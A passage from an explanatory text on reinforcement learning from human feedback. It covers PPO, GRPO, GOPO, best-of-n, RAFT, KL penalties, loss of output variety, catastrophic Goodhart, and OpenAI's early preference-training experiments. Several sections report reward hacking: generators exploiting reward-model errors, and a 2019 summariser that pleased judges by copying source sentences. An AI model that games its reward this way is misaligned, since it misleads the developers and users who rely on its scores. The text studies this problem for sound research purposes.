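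The alternative is to treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation in which the generator takes it. The reward model still scores only the finished output, so a value network (or critic), usually another copy of the language model, predicts the final reward from each partial output. If the prediction rises after a token, that token was probably a good choice.

Lambert illustrates this with a response that receives a reward of 0.73. The value network predicts 0.45 at the first token, 0.55 at the second, and so on up to 0.73. Subtracting the first prediction from the final reward gives the first token an advantage of 0.28. Subtracting it from the second prediction instead gives 0.10. The second method is less noisy because it ignores everything that happened later, but it is biased if the value network is wrong. PPO usually blends the two, with a setting called λ that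 runs from 0 (only the next prediction) to 1 (only the final reward).

### PPO: small steps on reused samples

Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples before drawing new ones.

1. The generator produces a batch of outputs, and the program records the probability it gave each token. The generator at this moment is the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. The reward model scores each finished output.
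3. The value network makes its prediction at every token, and the program computes an advantage $A_t$ for each.
4. The program takes a few gradient steps on the batch, commonly one to four according to Lambert.
5. It also trains the value network to predict the rewards more closely, then discards the batch and starts again.

After the first gradient step, the samples come from a generator that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\cdot)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid\cdot)$. The correction becomes unreliable as the two move apart, so PPO also removes the incentive to move far. It maximises the average over tokens of

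$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where clip forces the ratio into the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Take ε = 0.2 and treat each toy output as one token. C has a positive advantage, so the objective rewards making it more likely until its probability reaches 0.12, which is 1.2 times 0.1. Beyond that the objective is flat and C's gradient is zero. For A, which has a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once its probability drops below 0.48. The clipping works in one direction only. If C somehow became less likely despite its positive advantage, the full gradient would still pull it back.

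PPO can require four models in memory at once: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The generator and the value network are being trained, so they also need memory for gradients and optimiser data.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models. PPO came from games and robotics, where training starts from random behaviour and one bad update can wreck it. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are much more stable. When they lowered λ from 1 towards 0, the reward got steadily worse, which means the bias added by the value network mattered more than the noise it removed. Clipping applied less than 5% of the time, and switching it off did no harm.

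They then compared the algorithms on summarising Reddit posts and on answering as a helpful and harmless assistant. GPT-4 judged each model's outputs against reference texts from the datasets. The table gives each model's win percentage.

| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
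| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token by token, learned baseline, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth rows most directly compare treating an output as one action with treating it as many. Their scores are almost the same on two of the three tests, so the token-by-token version gained nothing from its extra network. The gap between RLOO and PPO is harder to interpret. On the Llama dialogue test, PPO's answers averaged only 17 tokens against 61 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had settled on a poor strategy. A better-tuned PPO might have done much better, though sensitivity to tuning was already one of the complaints against PPO. In addition, the judge was a language model, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not check its verdicts against people's.

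A value network that needed fewer computing resources would weaken the case against PPO. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that a reward model already produces a score at every token, but ordinary training ignores all except the last. He added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the next token's score, so that each score approximates the final reward expected from that point. Given only the first halves of two responses, an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 51% of the time, about chance. The extra terms raised this to 85% and barely changed accuracy on complete responses. On the faulty Fibonacci answer, the score drops sharply at the 10 and then partly recovers.

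The same frozen model can then serve as both reward model and value network. In Nikulkov's PPO runs, this cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar scores on held-out prompts. An AI judge rated the generator from a variant with a small trainable add-on for the value network about equal to the ordinary one (33.7% wins against 34.3%). Freezing the value network did not noticeably hurt these runs, although its predictions could become outdated as the generator changes, because the expected reward for a partial answer depends on how the generator would finish it.

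### GRPO: scores relative to the group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but drops the value network. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it for mathematical reasoning, and researchers have since adapted it to image generators. Like RLOO, it draws a group of $G$ outputs for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

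$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the group A, A, B, C the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Some versions divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes the advantages slightly closer to zero. Every token of an output gets that output's advantage. The program then takes clipped gradient steps as in PPO, usually with a drift penalty added directly to the loss. GRPO keeps the same three models in memory as RLOO, or two where a unit test or known answer replaces the reward model.

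Without the division, the toy advantages would be −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25, which are three quarters of RLOO's. Lambert shows that the two differ by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, so the choice between them hardly matters. The division has a larger effect. Rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2, so a prompt on which the samples nearly tie influences training as much as one on which they differ greatly. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct sample gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but 1 if four are correct. A version called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to remove this bias. Lambert notes a drawback of leaving it out, since a hard problem that only one sample solved may be the one worth learning from.

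Clipping token by token causes problems in long outputs from very large models. A token whose ratio leaves the permitted range stops contributing any gradient, and this can happen to a rare token that begins an important step of reasoning. Two later variants, GSPO and CISPO, address this. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole output, averaged over its length. CISPO limits the weight of each token's gradient without ever setting it to zero.

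### When the scores are too close together

All these advantages are differences between scores, so the size of the differences affects how fast a generator learns. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. It ranks them correctly, but the policy gradient is a tenth of what it was. A higher learning rate would fix this if every difference had shrunk by the same factor, but it would not help with a reward model that separates outputs widely in general and gives nearly equal scores to the outputs this generator tends to produce.

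Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how training time depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the generator's own samples. It is 0.45 in the original toy case and 0.0045 with the compressed scores. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. The bound applies to raising either the true reward or the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. They also proved, for a simplified generator with a separate logit for every output, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to train against than one that gets almost every comparison wrong, provided the inaccurate one scores a good output far above the rest.

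To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO against several reward models, all rescaled to a common range. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. One of the learned reward models ordered pairs of the generator's own outputs correctly only 66% of the time but had a reward variance of 0.63. The researchers also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The true reward rose considerably more slowly when the generator was trained on this compressed version than when it was trained on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

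After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow to train against, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. The advantage of high variance also faded in longer runs, where gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and the true reward sometimes fell.

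A second experiment used four public reward models and several generators, and the best reward model differed from one generator to another. Training against the reward model with the highest variance always raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it. Developers therefore can't choose a reward model from a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone, regardless of the generator. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, should offset some of the slowness, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

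### GOPO: ranks instead of scores

GRPO still lets the spacing of the scores within a group determine the advantages. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, a paper from February of that year, proposed to discard the spacing altogether. Reward models learn from comparisons, the argument goes, so their ordering of two outputs is more trustworthy than the distance between them. Group ordinal policy optimisation (GOPO) sorts the $G$ samples by reward, gives the best an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of sample $i$, with 1 for the best,

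$$A_i=2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Everything else stays as in GRPO. Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference with five samples, one of which scores far above the rest.

| Reward | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −0.92 | −0.33 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 1.71 |
| GOPO advantage | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The outlier dominates under GRPO, and the three middling samples all become less likely. GOPO instead spreads their advantages from −1 to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reward model is accurate enough to separate a sample scoring 0.1 from one scoring −0.1. If it isn't, GOPO turns noise into a strong training signal. The toy group is the most extreme case, because the formula has no rule for ties and would give one copy of A an advantage of −0.67 and the other −2. GOPO also discards the spacing between rewards, which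 carries some information about how strongly judges agree.

The tests used groups of eight samples and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On summaries and open-ended chat, GOPO's reward stayed above GRPO's throughout training. GOPO reached GRPO's final score on held-out prompts after 50% to 70% of the steps. GPT-5 also compared outputs from the two methods at the same point in training, on five criteria with a majority vote. GOPO won between 46% and 62% of these comparisons, depending on the model, the task, the checkpoint and the randomness of sampling. Its lead was clearest on summaries with the smallest and largest models, but many chat results were close to even. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, the best checkpoints of the two methods differed by less than one percentage point.

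Part of GOPO's speed may come from taking larger steps. Its advantages have a mean square of $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$, or about 1.7 for groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO's gradients are larger and that the generator drifts from the reference model faster as a result. Both methods used the same learning rate, so at the same training step the GOPO generator has drifted further. Comparing the methods at equal drift would show more clearly what the ranks themselves contribute. The results also don't cover human judges or models above 8 billion parameters.

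### Best-of-n: choosing without training

The reward model can also improve outputs without changing the generator. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. The toy generator produces C with probability 0.1 on each draw, so the best of four draws is C with probability $1-0.9^4\approx0.34$. The best is A only if all four draws are A, which happens 13% of the time, and it is B the remaining 53% of the time. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.21.

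Best-of-n cannot move the distribution of outputs very far. Suppose every output has a different reward and a tiny probability, and let $u$ be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below a given one. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all fall below it. The KL divergence is then

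$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. The divergence is below this limit when some outputs are likely enough to turn up twice, as in the toy case. For $n=4$ the limit is 0.64 and the toy value is 0.52. Even with $n=1{,}000$ the divergence can't exceed 5.9.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for A, B and C lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 1 and 2. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, even if its scores are very close together, whereas policy gradient training with such a model can be slow.

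The drawback is that every answer takes $n$ times as much generation, plus $n$ calls to the reward model, for as long as the system is in use. Each further improvement also takes more additional draws as $n$ grows. To return C at least 90% of the time, the toy system would need 22 draws per answer.

### Fine-tuning on the best samples

In reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), the generator produces several outputs per prompt during training, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring output for each prompt, using the same next-token loss as in its original training. RAFT doesn't use PPO's probability ratio, clipping or value network. Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning can run one after another, so the generator and reward model don't have to be in memory at the same time.

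If the toy generator learned to match its best-of-four winners exactly, it would produce A, B and C with probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. Repeating the process would raise the probability of C to 0.81, the same as choosing the best of 16 from the original generator, though each winner would be chosen from only four draws. After this training, the generator would need only one draw per answer.

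The generator learns nothing from the outputs RAFT rejects. Given the samples A, A, B, C, RAFT trains it only to produce C, the best output, while RLOO also makes A less likely. When all four samples are A, RAFT trains the generator to produce A, its worst output, while RLOO makes no change. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat RAFT in every setting they tried. With two samples per prompt, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons against the reference texts and RAFT won 56.1%, averaged over their three tests. With four samples, the gap narrowed to 61.9% against 59.5%. When they added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much more than RLOO's, because a single wrong score can change which sample ranks highest, and RAFT trains only on that sample.

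## Why is the generator kept close to its starting point?

If training maximizes only expected reward, the best generator produces the top-scoring output every time. In the toy case, it would answer C to every request. Developers usually don't want this, so they subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the generator moves away from the reference model.

One reason is that the reward model becomes less reliable as the generator moves away from the outputs that people ranked. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a generator that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

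Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, even with a perfect reward model, maximising expected reward penalises every output that is slightly worse than the best. Someone who asked for ten story ideas would get the same idea ten times. Researchers had already seen this collapse in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive. Variety can be useful even when a request has one best answer, because the spread of outputs can show how uncertain the generator is.

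### The penalised objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the usual objective is the expected reward minus the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient β:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Writing out the divergence puts everything into one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

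The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the generator matches $\pi^*$. So the best generator multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises.

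With β = 1, the toy outputs A, B and C have factors of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their total of 2.15 gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
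| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |

The penalised optimum has the highest expected reward of any distribution with the same divergence. For example, best-of-four sampling gets an expected reward of 1.21 at a divergence of 0.52, while the penalised optimum at that divergence would get 1.26.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the factors by the same amount, which cancels out, so the arbitrary constant in rewards learned from rankings does not affect the optimum. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A β of 0.05 may therefore be a weaker or stronger penalty in one experiment than in another.

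The formula also shows that the penalty can limit the effect of a reward model's error on a rare output, but only if β is large enough relative to the error. Suppose the toy generator could produce a fourth output, D, which is gibberish with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5. Without a penalty, the best generator produces only D. With β = 1, the probability of D is 0.07%, but with β = 0.25 it rises to 94%.

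Z is a sum over every possible text, so developers can't compute the optimum for a language model directly. They use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the same formula to train a generator without a separate reward model.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, then renormalises. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. Reinforcement learning with the penalty is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a given model can represent.

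With Bradley–Terry rewards and β = 1, the update multiplies the odds of C against B by e ≈ 2.72, which is also the odds that a judge prefers C to B. At β = 0.25, the factor is about 55, as if four judges had each independently chosen C.

On this reading, a generator trained with the penalty still writes fluent text because its fluency comes from the prior. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. If developers want a chatbot that never swears, they can define the target as the reference model with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. They could then train a generator to match that target, or sample from the reference model and discard any outputs that contain swearing.

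Korbak and colleagues even doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the text, while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the penalised version. This is a fair argument about why the method works, but it doesn't show that the target is good. If the reward model overrates long answers, the posterior will too. Developers also choose β, and so decide whether a judge's preference counts once or four times, whereas the evidence in an ordinary Bayesian update has a definite strength. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given and offers little guidance on such settings.

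### How much variety survives

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. In practice, however, that probability may be very small. At β = 0.25, ten answers drawn from the toy generator would all be C more than half the time.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) argues that the objective itself causes the loss of variety, whichever algorithm optimises it. The relative probability of two outputs changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an output's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other at any β. If two equally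 good solutions start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the second stays a hundred times less likely than the first however long training lasts.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of variety with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They compared a version fine-tuned on examples with one further trained by PPO against a learned reward, with β = 0.05. They generated 16 outputs from each version for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the outputs differed in wording, meaning and logical implications. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for the same prompt, and on some measures it also made outputs for different prompts more alike. But the RLHF model did better on kinds of prompt that weren't in its training data, so the researchers describe a trade-off between variety and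 generalisation.

A generator may lose much of its variety before reinforcement learning starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the outputs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

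| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models, which probably explains its large initial drop in variety. Instruct learned from a broader mix, although its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. Reinforcement learning changed the average very little in both, even though it had no KL penalty, but it removed 37% of the original variety from Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These rewards were verifiable, so we can't infer from the Olmo results how much variety the same models would have lost if trained against a learned reward. The results therefore don't contradict Kirk and colleagues.

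Some lost variety is welcome, because wrong answers also differ from one another and removing them reduces variety. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of small programming tasks. The harm is clearer in story writing. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons, yet their variety of meaning had fallen by 63%. The Think stories used a much wider range of wording than before, so counting distinct phrases alone would have shown an improvement.

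Several recent methods try to keep more variety by changing the generator's training target. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. In the example of two equally good solutions, adding β ln 100 to the rarer one's reward would make them equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety in language models and a molecule generator, with no loss of quality.

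*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the probability of the output that earned it. This pushes the generator towards probabilities proportional to reward, which would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the toy case. The method seems better suited to verifiable rewards than to learned ones because it needs a meaningful zero. If the toy rewards were 100, 101 and 102, which are equally valid, it would make all three outputs about equally likely.

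*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty. Its variety scores were 16.7% higher than those of ordinary RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but only 6.2% higher with the 7-billion-parameter version.

Another approach reverses the divergence between the generator and its target. The usual form, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averages over the generator's own outputs, so it only slightly penalizes a generator that never produces one kind of good answer. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the target's outputs and penalizes such an omission heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this requires samples from a target that nobody can sample directly, and proposes an approximation. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that reversing the penalty towards the reference model is a different change, and that it doesn't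 necessarily produce a more varied generator.

### Applying the penalty during training

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm in the KL divergence splits into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

The training program runs the frozen reference model on each sampled output and compares the generator's probability for each token with the reference model's. In PPO training, the program usually subtracts β times the log of the generator-to-reference probability ratio from each token's reward and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward.

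The toy example shows how the penalty stops the drift if each output is treated as one token. Suppose β = 1 and training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. C's penalised reward is now 2 − ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.39, B's is still 1, and A's has risen to 0 − ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 1.10. C now has the lowest penalised reward, so the next updates make it less likely again. At the optimum, all three penalised rewards equal 0.77, so every advantage is zero and the average update is zero too.

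In GRPO, the penalty is usually part of the loss. A common version is $\rho-1-\ln\rho$ for each token, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the generator's. This quantity is never negative, unlike the log-ratio $-\ln\rho$ for a single token, but both have the same average over the generator's samples. The penalty is 0.81 for a token whose probability rises from 0.1 in the reference model to 0.5 in the generator, and 0.90 for one whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

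Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. They can also stop training once the divergence reaches a limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that explicit penalties often have little advantage over early stopping, since at the same divergence they produce more proxy reward but no more true reward.

Real training may also stop short of the optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed how much a reward model favoured features such as headers and lists, then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter generator against it. At first, the generator's use of these features changed at a rate that didn't depend on β. The change later levelled off at about half of what the formula predicts. In one experiment with β set to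 0.005, training behaved as if β were about 0.003 to 0.007 larger. The generator therefore stayed closer to its starting point than the penalty alone would explain. The experiments used only one small generator, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

### Why some developers drop the penalty

There is much less reason to use the penalty when the reward is verifiable. A program that checks a sum against a known answer, for example, is as accurate on unfamiliar outputs as on familiar ones. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs, and it lets the generator move far from a poor starting point. Olmo 3's training with verifiable rewards omits the penalty.

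*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a mostly theoretical analysis of tasks that involve finding valid paths, concludes that the variety of the generator's outputs keeps falling without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems. This trade-off can improve performance on new problems if the starting model is already capable, but a weak starting model may hold the generator back.

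Developers usually keep the penalty when they train against a learned reward. Lambert considers some form of regularisation necessary here because the reward is only a proxy for what people want.

### When a small divergence still allows large errors

KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay small while a few outputs change drastically. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this makes the KL penalty useless. They treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

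Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t² under the reference model. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A generator that produces them once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 in expected reward. Its divergence from the reference model is about 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) ≈ 0.01. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gives the same gain for a divergence of about 0.0002. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is $e^{-t}$, producing errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs would require a divergence of about 10.

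Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some generator achieves an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from that model. If true quality is light-tailed, such a generator is on average no better than the reference model, despite its high reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

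Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the penalised optimum grows without bound as β falls towards zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, a judge who overrates confident answers will make larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others.

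To see which case applies, the researchers examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored about 1.9 above the average output, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the expected reward by about 0.02.

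This is decent evidence that these two reward models don't have the problem. However, light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail. The theorem shows that bad generators with small divergences exist, but not that training will find them. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward. In the example above, a cap of 100 would limit the gain from one bad output in a thousand to about 0.1.

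## Do people prefer the outputs of language models trained this way?

People usually prefer the outputs of models trained this way, often by a wide margin. The main evidence comes from three OpenAI experiments published between 2019 and 2022, on writing style, summaries and the requests customers typed into GPT-3. The 2019 experiment also produced a summariser that judges liked for a reason its developers hadn't intended.

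### Happy endings and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue short passages from books. Judges picked the most positive of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The continuations were only about 24 tokens long, so the tasks mostly tested style. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter at a police station. In one of the original model's continuations, a character introduced herself and her friend. After training for positivity, the model had the officer turn to them with a smile and wish the ladies a good afternoon.

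The researchers compared models on 1,024 passages and took the majority vote of three judges. A model trained on 5,000 human choices beat the original 88% of the time on positivity, and the result for description was about the same. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. The model trained for positivity also won 77% of comparisons with one trained to score well on a sentiment classifier that the researchers had built from Amazon reviews. The classifier was therefore a poor substitute for asking people about this kind of text.

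Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and news articles, then compared the resulting summarisers with several alternatives. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the reward-trained model won.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 97 | 80 |
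| The human summaries themselves | 96 | 84 |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45 | 40 |

The last row shows how a model of this size could beat human writers 96% of the time. The model had learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, mostly skipping greetings and other preamble. Judges had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but none about copying.

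Copying has an advantage, since a copied sentence is usually true of the article. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, the copying model was accurate in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news. The model fine-tuned on human summaries was accurate in 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated sentences. Starting reinforcement learning from that fine-tuned model cut copying to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 and 20 of the summaries were accurate, and judges preferred the copying model.

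Judges also preferred the opening three sentences of the source text to the human summaries, in 97% of comparisons for Reddit and 89% for news, and accuracy doesn't explain this. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges just looked for copied text, which is a quick way to check a summary. On the Reddit task, the researchers agreed with the judges on the better summary only 46% of the time, and with each other about 60% of the time. Because new judgements arrived continuously during training, the reward model might already have learned from a careless judge's choices before anyone noticed.

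The experiment showed that training against a learned reward could satisfy a group of judges very effectively, but it was much weaker evidence that the summaries were good. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workers who supplied its training data.

### Summaries with better-trained judges

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI supervised its labellers more closely than in its earlier attempt. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them, and gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

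"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The dataset had 123,169 posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it, and the training used about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

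The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, at about 70%, partly because it wrote longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the figure fell to about 65%. Length accounted for around a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size trained only to imitate examples. In separate ratings of overall quality, labellers gave full marks to 45% of the reward-trained model's summaries, compared with 20% of the imitation-trained model's and 23% of the posters' own summaries. The improvement was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included.

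Reddit users are not professional editors, so the summaries they write of their own posts are a fairly weak baseline. But the reward model's scores reflected more than polish. When the researchers swapped who had done what to whom in the posters' summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

The summariser also worked on news articles without any training on news. Labellers rated it almost as highly as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. This suggests that it had learned something about summarising in general. Here too, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers checked this by hand and mostly agreed with the labellers, so the judges who showed a similar preference in 2019 may not have been entirely careless.

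When the researchers optimized the generator more strongly against an earlier version of the reward model, people eventually liked the summaries less.

### InstructGPT: any request a customer might make

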